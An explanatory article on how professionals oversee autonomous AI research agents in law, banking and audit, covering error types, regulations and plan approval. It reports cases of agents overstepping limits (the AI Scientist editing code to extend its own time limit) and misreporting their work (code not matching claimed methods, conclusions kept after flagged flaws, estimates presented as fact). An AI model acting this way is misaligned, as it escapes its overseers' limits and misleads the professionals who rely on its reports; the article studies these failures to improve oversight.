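# Human oversight of autonomous AI research agents in regulated professional work

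## What a research agent does and where a professional can step in

Human oversight of AI research agents means directing, watching and checking AI systems that carry out whole research tasks for a professional. A research agent takes a question, plans the work, uses tools such as search and code over many steps, and writes up the result. A run is one complete task, from the question to the report. Lawyers use these agents to research case law, credit analysts to report on borrowers, and auditors to examine a company's accounts. Clinicians and scientists use them too. The responsible professional, the person who signs or relies on the work, still answers for it to a regulator, a court or a client.

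### From question to report

A basic chatbot gives one output in reply to one query, while an agent carries out many steps with no person directly involved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this makes the system more opaque and oversight harder. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that chooses its own next action, which excludes systems that a person prompts at every step. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 scientific research tasks to eight agent systems and recorded an average of 92.3 steps per run.

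*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, explains that an agent has two main parts. A language model interprets the goal and plans the steps to reach it. An action layer, the software that connects the model to tools, files and outside services, carries out the plan. The output of each action (such as a search result, a table of figures or an error message) goes to the model, which may revise the plan before the next step.

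OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes the same sequence from the user's side. The user describes the outcome they want and can add files, pick websites or connect a company's document store. The system may ask clarifying questions. It then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit, and starts to search and read. The user can follow its progress and interrupt to change the focus or the permitted sources. At the end, the user receives a report with citations or links, a list of the sources used and a history of the agent's activity.

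Products for particular professions follow a similar pattern. For example, CoCounsel Legal's Deep Research feature works inside Westlaw, a database of cases and statutes. According to *What is Deep Research?*, published by its maker, Thomson Reuters, the feature identifies the legal concepts in a question, chooses which Westlaw tools to use, and searches repeatedly, refining its analysis each time. It takes account of Westlaw's warning flags on cases that later courts may have overruled. Its report comes with a log of the questions it explored, the sources it consulted and the conclusions it reached.

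In finance, the ratings and data company Moody's offers agents that work inside Anthropic's Claude. Each agent handles a specialised part of preparing a credit memo, a lender's written analysis of a borrower. PYMNTS's *Moody’s Integrates AI Agents With Anthropic’s Claude* relays a September 2025 report that this cut preparation time from 40 hours to two minutes. The figure covers only preparation, so if checking takes as long as before, it becomes nearly all of the human work, and the pressure to shorten it grows.

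The accounting firm KPMG went further in a 2026 trial, running more than 100 agents on the finances of an unnamed FTSE 250 company alongside a conventional human audit, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*, which relays the Financial Times. The agents gathered and analysed data in every phase of the audit and drafted preliminary conclusions, but KPMG did not use the trial to sign off the accounts. In November, KPMG (2026) also announced the US launch of KPMG Clara intelligence, a product in which auditors direct and review workflows that agents run.

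### The gap between goal, plan and execution

People delegate actions to ordinary software, but when they give an agent a goal, they also delegate discretion, which Passi and Singh define as the judgment about what procedure to follow. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asks an agent to do and what it does the "goal-plan-execution gap." The gap can arise when the agent turns the goal into a plan, because it may misread what the user meant or make a wrong assumption. It can also arise when the agent carries out the plan, because it may lose track of earlier information, mishandle an unusual case or fail when using a tool.

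An early example is the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its users could set a time limit for each experiment. In testing, when some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster. A reader who saw only the final result would not have known that the system had tried to change the limit.

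Passi and Singh also distinguish an agent's working from a method. A method is an agreed way of doing a task, which lets other people trust, reproduce or contest the result. An agent's working is the steps it happened to take, including substitutions and shortcuts that may not show in the output. The distinction comes from science, but it fits audit and credit analysis at least as well, since professionals in those fields often vouch for the procedure too.

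Four conditions, on their account, make oversight effective:

- *Knowledge* is an adequate understanding of what the agent can do, how it fails and what its controls are for.
- *Observation* means seeing and interpreting the intermediate steps, assumptions and retrieved information as well as the output.
- *Control* means directing the work, for instance by limiting the agent's access to data or ruling out a course of action.
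- *Intervention* means stepping in to pause, redirect, correct or reverse the work before errors compound.

Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. A pause button does little for a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In the systems that Passi and Singh studied, builders mostly provided intervention and some control, and neglected knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

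The framework is an argument based on close observation, largely in one computational biology laboratory, and on earlier research on automation. It does not measure how many more errors a reviewer catches when all four conditions hold. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for this kind of measurement, proposing that evaluations of oversight record detection, the quality of the intervention, the time and mental effort spent, and how well the work recovered. Under this proposal, a system would get no credit for merely having an approval button.

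### Four places to act

A professional can act before the run starts, while it is under way, in the record it leaves behind, and on the finished report.

Before the run, the professional frames the question, sets the period and sources, and limits what the agent may open or change. Many products add plan approval, in which a person accepts, edits or rejects the proposed steps before work begins. During the run, the professional can watch progress and read the agent's visible reasoning, the text that shows its thinking as it works. Some systems also offer step approval, in which a person allows or refuses a single action.

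After the agent finishes, a professional can review the audit trail, which records the instructions, model version, tool calls, retrieved documents, outputs and human approvals. They can also check the report against its citations and redo its calculations. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a training page, tells users to validate key claims and inspect citations at this stage.

According to Daily Pioneer, people stepped in at several of these points in KPMG's trial. They set the objectives, intervened when an agent failed to match regulations with company records, and challenged the conclusions. The system also logged every interaction with a timestamp.

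Each point where a professional can step in gives them different information, so one cannot replace another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in how the agent later calls a tool. Timing also matters, because a person who is asked for approval after the agent has done something irreversible can no longer prevent it. This is less of a problem with research agents than with agents that send payments or delete files. OpenAI's deep research, for example, reads from connected applications but does not write to them. Much of the harm from a bad research run therefore occurs only when somebody relies on the report, which leaves time to use the audit trail and check the text first.

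There is good reason to distinguish the agent's record from its report, although Passi and Singh group both under post-hoc auditing. Fei and colleagues found that many failures can't be detected from the report alone, because the report misdescribes the agent's own files and the error shows only when the two are compared. They tested two AI judges against human experts on 50 runs. A judge that read only the transcript found 63.5% of the failure patterns the experts had marked, and one that could open all the files and run the code found 80.7%. The second judge also used a structured checklist, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

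Less is known about how people divide their effort in practice. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who used coding agents at work. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed its output afterwards, and they talked most about review. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. When they noticed a problem midway, redirecting the agent was unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

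Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that their participants skipped monitoring because they gave agents small, quick tasks. A lawyer or analyst who commissions a long report has not divided the work into small tasks, and so has more reason to monitor the agent and much more activity to follow. The sample is also narrow, because 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

### Five kinds of error

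What a professional is looking for at these four places falls into five kinds.

- **Scope error:** the agent answers a different question from the one the professional needed answered. *Example: a lawyer asks for the law as it stood in March 2023 and gets the law as it stands today.*
- **Omission:** the agent never looks for relevant evidence, or finds it and leaves it out. *Example: a drug-safety summary leaves out a trial that found liver damage.*
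- **Source error:** a claim cites a source that does not exist or does not support it. *Example: a brief cites a real judgment for a rule that the judgment does not contain.*
- **Method error:** the analysis departs from the accepted procedure, even if the result looks right. *Example: an agent tests the ten largest invoices when the audit procedure calls for a random sample.*
- **Misreport:** the report describes the work or its findings differently from what the agent did or found. *Example: the report describes a reconciliation of twelve bank statements, and the agent opened nine.*

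All five appear in tests of current systems. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, describes agents that used the latest web data when the question set an earlier cutoff, so information that was accurate at the time of the search was wrong for the period in question. The same benchmark found fluent reports that covered the broad topic but left out names, figures or dates that the task had asked for. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) attributes 10.55% of the failures it classified to misunderstood requirements. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published scientific findings, distinguishes runs that drift to another question from runs that change the method, for example by dropping an essential control condition. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), when sources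 conflict, agents may rely on whichever they found early or most prominently, and carry unverified claims into the report.

Fei and colleagues give the fullest counts of these failures. In 72.1% of their 800 runs, the agent's code did not match the method it claimed to use, which is a misreport. In 68.1%, the agent replaced the measure the task required with one it could reach, which is a method error. The agent searched too little in 54.9% of runs, and in 19.0% it cited sources that did not support the sentence.

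A law firm or a bank should not assume that these rates apply directly to its own work. The tasks were open scientific problems, no person intervened, and an AI judge assigned the labels. The judge's agreement with human experts was good but imperfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement). Newer models have since appeared. The comparison between systems may carry over better than the rates themselves. Invented sources and other fabricated evidence ranged from 13 runs in 100 for one system to 61 in 100 for another, whereas claims that the agent's own work did not support appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight systems. A firm that buys a stronger model can therefore expect fewer invented citations, but perhaps not fewer misreports of the agent's own work.

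The agents' own review did not solve the problem either. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a critical flaw in its work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. In those cases, a person could at least find the written warning. Omissions can be much harder to spot. Martin, in *The AI Law Professor*, a column on legal technology, imagines a law firm whose agent ignores the case law of certain jurisdictions for three months, until a junior associate happens to notice. A complete log would list what the agent searched, but the reader would have to know the field well enough to see what was missing.

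### A hypothetical case: the lender's report

A credit analyst at a regulated lender is considering a loan to a group of companies. The lender will base its decision on an underwriting package. The analyst's credit memo will form the core of that package, which is the usual practice in commercial banks according to S&P Global's *CreditCompanion™ in Action* (2026). The analyst asks a research agent for a report on the borrower.

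The group has five subsidiaries of similar size, and the parent company has no debt of its own. The agent sensibly plans to calculate the group's total debt from the subsidiaries' accounts. During the run, however, it opens the accounts of only one subsidiary. It finds debt of €40 million, assumes the other four owe the same amount, and multiplies by five. The report gives total group debt as €200 million and cites that subsidiary's accounts, which are genuine. But two of the other subsidiaries have borrowed €100 million each, and the true total is €320 million.

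Of the report's 200 checkable claims, only the debt figure is wrong, but the error is material. The analyst judges how heavily the group has borrowed by dividing its debt by its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which are €80 million. The agent's debt figure of €200 million gives a ratio of 2.5, while the correct figure of €320 million gives 4. The lender's policy sends any borrower above 3.5 to a senior credit committee, so this loan avoids a review it should have had.

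The basic error is in the method, since the accepted procedure is to add up what every subsidiary owes to outside lenders. Passi and Singh saw an agent take the same kind of shortcut with laboratory data. Here the shortcut led to three other errors: the agent left four sets of accounts unread, cited a source that does not support a group total, and presented an estimate as a fact. The evidence against the figure is in the list of files the agent opened, the calculation that multiplies by five, and the cited accounts, but nothing in the report's wording would lead the analyst to any of them.

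## What the rules require of the responsible professional

The lender is responsible for the €200 million figure, although an agent produced it. Regulators and professional bodies have mostly kept their existing rules and applied them to AI, so the firm or the person who signs remains responsible. The rules differ more in what people must review. Some require a professional to check each piece of work, such as a court filing or an audit file. Others require the firm to test and monitor the system that produces the work, but a lender could do this well and still misstate one borrower's debt.

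The texts also differ in legal force. Most of what regulators have published about agents is guidance, which explains how existing rules apply but adds no new duties.

### Banks in the United States

From 2011, the main US standard for checking a bank's models was a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the letter's best-known idea, "effective challenge".

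Effective challenge is critical analysis in which experts assess a model's risks and get the model changed where necessary. They need to know the subject, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. A junior analyst who finds a flaw but cannot get it fixed would not meet the standard.

However, the new guidance does not cover research agents. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The regulators also define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory. This leaves out simple arithmetic, so the agent's multiplication in the lender's case might have fallen outside the guidance even without the footnote. The regulators cannot enforce the guidance itself. They will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still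 act on legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

Under the same footnote, banks are to rely on their own risk management and governance for any tool the guidance omits, so the excluded agents are still subject to controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

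A bank could choose to apply effective challenge to its agents anyway, but it would have to decide what the experts should challenge. The standard covers a model's whole life, from development to monitoring. Experts who tested an agent this way might learn how often it extrapolates from one subsidiary to a whole group, but not whether it did so in a particular credit memo. Somebody would still have to review the memo, and the analyst who framed the question and approved the plan may not be independent enough for that review to count as effective challenge.

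The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (November 2026) introduces a more specific framework for its examiners to use when reviewing how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, taken from a recent executive order, and here it covers ordinary AI systems.

The OCC (2026) suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow. A bank may classify an agent by those consequences, how much agency it hands over and the degree of human oversight. These factors matter more than the agent's technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

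A credit memo looks fairly safe by that example because it is an internal draft, but the framework's other factors suggest it is riskier. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the decision's consequence and financial impact among them. The lender's memo determined which committee saw the loan. A bank would therefore have good reason to classify a research agent by the decisions that depend on its reports.

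The OCC also distinguishes two forms of human control. Under "human-in-the-loop" control, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. Step approval fits this description, as does a check of the finished memo before the committee sees it. Under "human-on-the-loop" control, a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and the practical ability to intervene, so a stop button alone would arguably not be enough.

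The framework suggests that before deploying an agent, banks document the agent's purpose, who may use it, which data and systems it may open, and what actions it may take. The document could also set out when a person must review the work or suspend the agent. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks, although it does indicate what an examiner may ask about.

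State agencies, which oversee about 79% of US banks, have similar material. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group had published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

### Broker-dealers in the United States

Broker-dealers are firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, requires each firm under Rule 3110 to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm bears final responsibility. FINRA intends its rules to be technology-neutral, so they apply when an agent drafts a report just as they do when an employee uses a spreadsheet.

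In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA (2025) discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary. Several of these risks bear directly on research:

- An agent may act without human validation and approval.
- It may go beyond what the user intended or authorised.
- A general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge that specialised work demands.
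- Reasoning over many steps can make a result hard to trace or explain, which complicates an audit.

In a later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, added that agents, unlike human employees, lack tacit knowledge. They may also lack the transparency and predictability that supervisors ordinarily take for granted. The lender's case illustrates the first point, since an experienced analyst would know without being told that five subsidiaries of similar size can have very different debts.

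The post also sorts the agents that firms had told FINRA's staff about into six types: conversation, software development, fraud detection, market surveillance, process automation and trade execution. Research agents have no category of their own, but they share features with the conversational and process-automation types. FINRA's report puts summarising documents and extracting information from them first among firms' uses of generative AI, so work close to research is already common.

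FINRA asks firms to consider four practical matters:

- how to monitor an agent's access to systems and its handling of data;
- where to place human oversight;
- how to track its actions and decisions;
- how to restrict what it can do.

For generative AI in general, it suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people review outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias.

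If the lender stored only the prompt and the output and did not track the research agent's actions, its file would not show which accounts the agent had opened.

FINRA states that neither the report nor the post creates new requirements. The binding duties on records come from existing rules, chiefly Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 under the Securities Exchange Act, which list the records a broker-dealer must make and keep. FINRA notes that record-keeping rules can apply to the use of generative AI, but in discussing agents it does not classify every intermediate step of a run as a required record.

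It also leaves the depth of review to the firm. The requirement for a "reasonably designed" system, tailored to the business, applies to the firm's arrangements as a whole and doesn't specify how many claims in a report a reviewer should check.

### Financial firms in the United Kingdom

The main UK text on agents in finance is *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in late November for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA holds the firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether they built the AI system or bought it. A UK lender that used Moody's agents inside Claude could not transfer this responsibility to Moody's or Anthropic. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) presents the statement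 as a reminder of firms' existing obligations.

The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create, and what controls are needed to manage those risks in real time and under stress. According to Albu, most of its other concerns involve agents that deal with consumers or act in the market by moving money, arranging borrowing or making investments. A research agent that only writes a credit memo does none of this, so the general statement on accountability matters most for it.

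Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, firms assign areas of responsibility to named individuals, called senior managers. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA can act against the manager responsible for it if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. That manager is often not the analyst who reads the agent's report. Most other staff, including analysts, come under separate conduct rules that require due skill, care and diligence.

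In the lender's case, the FCA could ask the analyst why nobody compared the debt figure with the subsidiaries' accounts, and ask the senior manager whether analysts had the training, time and records to make the comparison. Neither "reasonable steps" nor "due care" specifies a minimum check.

The FCA's general rules also require firms to keep orderly records, sufficient for the FCA to monitor their compliance. These rules cover a firm's whole business and do not specify what an agent's log must contain. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice published in October, gives more practical detail.

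### Lawyers in the United States

Lawyers have a more direct duty to check the work itself. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national professional body, addressed this duty in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. ABA opinions carry weight but do not bind lawyers, because each state sets its own rules of conduct. LawNext's *In first ethics ruling on gen AI, ABA says lawyers must have* (2024) reports that, under the opinion, lawyers must review the accuracy of all outputs from generative AI products. This duty follows from the duties of competence and candour to the court.

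The opinion treats AI as relevant to all of a lawyer's practice. The law firm Akerman quotes the opinion's list of duties, which also includes protecting client information, communicating with clients, supervising employees and agents, and charging reasonable fees.

The duty covers every output, but the ABA's committee considered that the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may verify less if the tool was built for legal work and past experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller sample and found its summaries accurate.

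This example applies less clearly to a research agent. Each contract summary is based on one document, and the task is the same every time. An agent chooses its own searches and sources, so a good result on one question is weaker evidence that the next will be good. The committee wrote before deep research products became widely available and did not address this difference. It also set no specific rule for keeping prompts or logs.

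Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in federal court personally certifies, after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances, that the filing's legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have, or are likely to have, evidential support. The rule has no exception for AI-written text. Some judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or to certify that a person checked the result.

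State bars have begun to address agents by name, and California's has gone furthest. The State Bar of California updated its *Generative AI Practical Guidance* in May 2026 to cover agents, according to the training company Internet For Lawyers. Under the guidance, lawyers must not let an agentic system make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review". The bar is concerned that when a system can start tasks and use outside tools, lawyers can more easily rely on its work without reviewing it at the time.

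The ban on unsupervised legal determinations could cover ordinary research. An agent asked for the limitation period on a claim may conclude that the client is too late to sue. That is a legal determination, even if it appears only in an internal memo. The guidance also requires lawyers to understand the nature and extent of the agent's autonomy, which would be difficult if they read only its reports.

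California and Oregon base the duty to supervise on different rules. The California committee that drafted the guidance notes that the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents. Oregon's Formal Opinion 2026-208 starts from Rule 5.3, which governs help from people who are not lawyers. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) explains that the Oregon bar applied this rule to the agent's vendor and did not treat the agent itself as an assistant. California's approach focuses on the agent's work, while Oregon's gives more weight to choosing and overseeing the vendor. The comparison is limited because Oregon's opinion concerns agents that deal with prospective clients, not research agents.

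Other states have added less. The Alabama State Bar's formal opinion, *Artificial Intelligence Use*, finds that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for the work. It applies to both sole practitioners and large firms but recognises that their resources differ. The opinion covers agentic as well as generative tools, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* defines AI broadly enough to include agents and future systems with substantial independence.

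### Auditors

Auditing standards contain the most detailed general rules on recording and reviewing work. They apply to an audit procedure whether a trainee, a spreadsheet or an agent carries it out. Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), and the UK's Financial Reporting Council issues its own version. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US-listed companies.

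Under ISA 220, the engagement partner, who leads the audit, takes overall responsibility for its quality. The partner must review the documentation on significant matters and significant judgments and, before signing the audit report, be satisfied that the team has enough appropriate evidence. The standard's explanatory material also warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

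Under ISA 230, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what procedures the team performed, what evidence it obtained and what conclusions it reached on significant matters. The file must identify the specific items tested, who did the work, who reviewed it, and the date and extent of the review. AS 1215, the PCAOB's documentation standard, uses a similar test and requires firms to keep the file for seven years.

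In the earlier example, an agent tests the ten largest invoices instead of a random sample. Its statement that it found no exceptions would not satisfy ISA 230, because the imagined auditor could not tell which invoices it had tested. A proper file would list them, and anyone who compared the list with the procedure could see the method error. The requirement to record the extent of review is unusual among the rules in this section. If a partner read only the agent's summary, the file should say so.

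These standards do not specify how much of an agent's activity belongs in the file. An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a procedure that a trainee would document in a paragraph. The standards require that the record explain the work and that the evidence be sufficient, and auditors must use professional judgment to decide whether both tests are met.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for logging and human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Most research agents that professionals use are probably not in that category.

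The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain that an AI system can be classed as high-risk under Article 6 of the Act in two ways. The first covers AI systems that are products already subject to EU safety law, or safety components of such products. An agent for clinicians can fall into this group if it counts as a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include parts of employment, education, credit and the administration of justice. A general research tool is not on that list, so its classification depends on its intended purpose.

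The Act's listed credit use covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies. This is narrower than assessing loan applications, which is how Euronews (2025) describes it. The lender's report on a corporate group is therefore not covered, but the same agent could be if the lender intended it for assessing sole traders, or owners who personally guarantee a company's loan.

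For law, the list covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. A research agent could therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it, but the same software would not be covered on this ground when a law firm uses it to advise a client. The list has no entry for financial audit.

Some systems in the listed areas are not classed as high-risk because they do not materially influence a decision, for example when they only do preparatory work. The draft guidelines define this exception narrowly. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation cannot count as preparatory, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. An agent that indexes a loan applicant's documents might qualify for the exception, but one that concludes that the applicant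 can afford the loan would not.

Splitting the work between several agents would not help either. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* explains that connected agents may count as a single system, which firms must assess from end to end. This could matter for products that give each part of a credit memo to a different agent. Firms that rely on the exception also need documentation.

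The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the drafts in May 2026 and scheduled the final versions for the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the drafts cover only classification. Guidance on the duties themselves is to follow.

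Even for high-risk systems, these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III uses in August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect three days after its publication on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The law moved other high-risk deadlines to 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

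Three articles will then matter most to a professional who uses a high-risk agent. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, in logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so it does not expressly require a credit agent's log to list every document the agent opened.

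Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system. These requirements resemble the combination of knowledge, observation, control and intervention that Passi and Singh consider necessary.

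Article 26 applies to the deployer, the firm that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also give them the support they need. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different rule. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

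The Act therefore describes a capable overseer in some detail but does not state how much of an output that person should check. Its only explicit numerical rule again concerns biometrics. For certain systems that identify people remotely, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

### The duties compared

| Setting | Who answers | What people review | What they record | Position on agents | Is adequate review defined? |
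|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | The bank | Models, through effective challenge; agents, under the bank's own controls | The OCC suggests documenting purpose, access and permitted actions | Outside the 2026 model guidance; within the OCC's framework for examiners | For models: expertise, independence and standing. For an agent's report: no |
| US broker-dealers | The firm | Its business, through a supervisory system | Records under Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4; FINRA also suggests prompt, output and action logs | Existing rules apply; FINRA lists risks and matters to consider | Only as a "reasonably designed" system |
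| UK financial firms | The firm and its senior managers | The system's autonomy, risks and controls | Orderly records that let the FCA monitor compliance | The FCA's November 2026 page | Only as "reasonable steps" and due care |
| US lawyers | The lawyer | The accuracy of all AI outputs | No specific AI log under Opinion 512 | Addressed by several state bars, most strictly in California | Partly: the depth depends on the tool and the task |
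| Auditors | The engagement partner | Significant matters, judgments and the evidence for them | Procedures, items tested, results, and who reviewed the work | General standards apply | Partly: by subject and by the quality of the file |
| EU high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | The provider and the deployer | The system's operation and output | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Covered only if the intended use is high-risk | By the overseer's abilities, not by the depth of the check |

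## Approving the plan and the steps

Regulators mostly leave firms to decide where people should step in during a run. The earliest opportunity is plan approval. Correcting the plan takes a few minutes of reading, while making the same correction after the run may mean starting again. Step approval comes later, with a person approving one action at a time.

Anthropic has moved its coding agent, Claude Code, towards plan approval. The company's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that when a task needs dozens of actions, repeated requests for permission cause friction and users sometimes ignore them. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan first, and can still intervene once work has begun. Anthropic finds that users most want to judge the overall strategy, though experiments suggest that they do not always judge it well.

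### What a plan shows and what it leaves open

A research plan usually lists the topics the agent will investigate and the order of its work. CoCounsel Legal produces multi-step plans that lawyers can review before the research begins, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research Capabilities* (2025). In OpenAI's deep research, the user can also restrict the agent to named websites, but only by leaving a full-web search option off. If the option is on, the agent prioritizes those sites but still searches the rest of the web.

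Some products skip plan approval by default. According to *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, Google's guide for developers who build the agent into their own software, the agent starts work at once unless the developer turns on "collaborative planning". With that setting on, the agent returns a plan, and the user can request changes over several rounds. Research begins when the software sends a request with the setting off or missing. A firm that builds a research tool on this agent should make sure that leaving out the setting by mistake cannot count as approval.

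Plans also vary in how much they disclose. The conference organiser AI Engineer shows a Gemini plan for research on small nuclear reactors with three stages: research websites, analyse results and create report. Those stages would fit almost any topic, so a reviewer has nothing to disagree with.

A longer plan can still leave its assumptions unstated. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write for them. The practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood the request but not whether its proposal would work. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". Similarly, a credit analyst may know from a meeting that a subsidiary has just borrowed to buy a factory, even though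 no document available to the agent mentions it.

Approving a plan also does not ensure that the agent will follow it. One of the practitioners had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of its work. Felder and colleagues also cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, in which the agents often departed from their plans, good plans improved the results, and poor plans led to worse results than no plan.

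The plan shown on screen may differ from the one the software follows. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which users plan jointly with an agent. It notes that the user's version of the plan differs from the agent's internal version, so the software has to translate every edit.

Legal research tools revise the plan as they work. Thomson Reuters (2026) says its UK Westlaw agent "iteratively improves" its research plan. In VentureBeat's *The anti-ChatGPT Thomson Reuters multi-agent system slashes 20-hour tasks*, the head of Westlaw Product explains that the agent follows a lead to the next case, then updates the plan. Good legal researchers do the same, since one judgment often points to a better line of argument. But unless the product prompts the lawyer to approve the changes, the lawyer has approved only the first version.

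### How to review a plan

Felder and colleagues built a system, also called Waypoint, that makes a coding agent set out its plan in a fixed form. The agent must state the expected result, what it will leave out, which sources it inspected and which it could not reach. It must explain its main choices and the alternatives it rejected, and attach a test to each phase. It must also label every important assumption as observed, claimed by a named source, to be tested later or merely asserted.

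Most of this carries over to research. With the addition of rules for when to stop and when to ask, it gives a procedure of six steps:

1. Check the question. The plan should name the company, person or legal issue, the date or period, and the decision that depends on the answer.
2. Check the sources. It should list the documents and databases the agent will use, and any it cannot open.
3. Check the method. For each figure or conclusion that the decision depends on, the plan should explain how the agent will reach it. The reviewer compares this with the accepted procedure and looks for unsupported assumptions.
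4. Check the exclusions. The reviewer should be able to see what the agent will ignore and decide whether that is safe.
5. Set a stopping rule. This defines what the agent must have found before it may finish, and how far it should search before it gives up.
6. Set the points where the agent must come back. These are events, such as a missing document, after which it must ask a person before it continues.

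The third step deserves the most time, because few people read a whole plan closely. Six of the 10 practitioners skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. That is reasonable for a developer, who can run the code to see whether it works. A lender cannot test a credit memo that way, and so has more reason to review the plan carefully.

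The sixth step should depend on an observable event rather than on whether the agent feels unsure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent has some awareness of its uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. Felder and colleagues cite research in which language models asked fewer clarifying questions than people did. An instruction to "ask if any accounts are missing" is therefore safer than "ask if unsure". It is also easier to enforce, because a reviewer can later check whether any accounts were missing.

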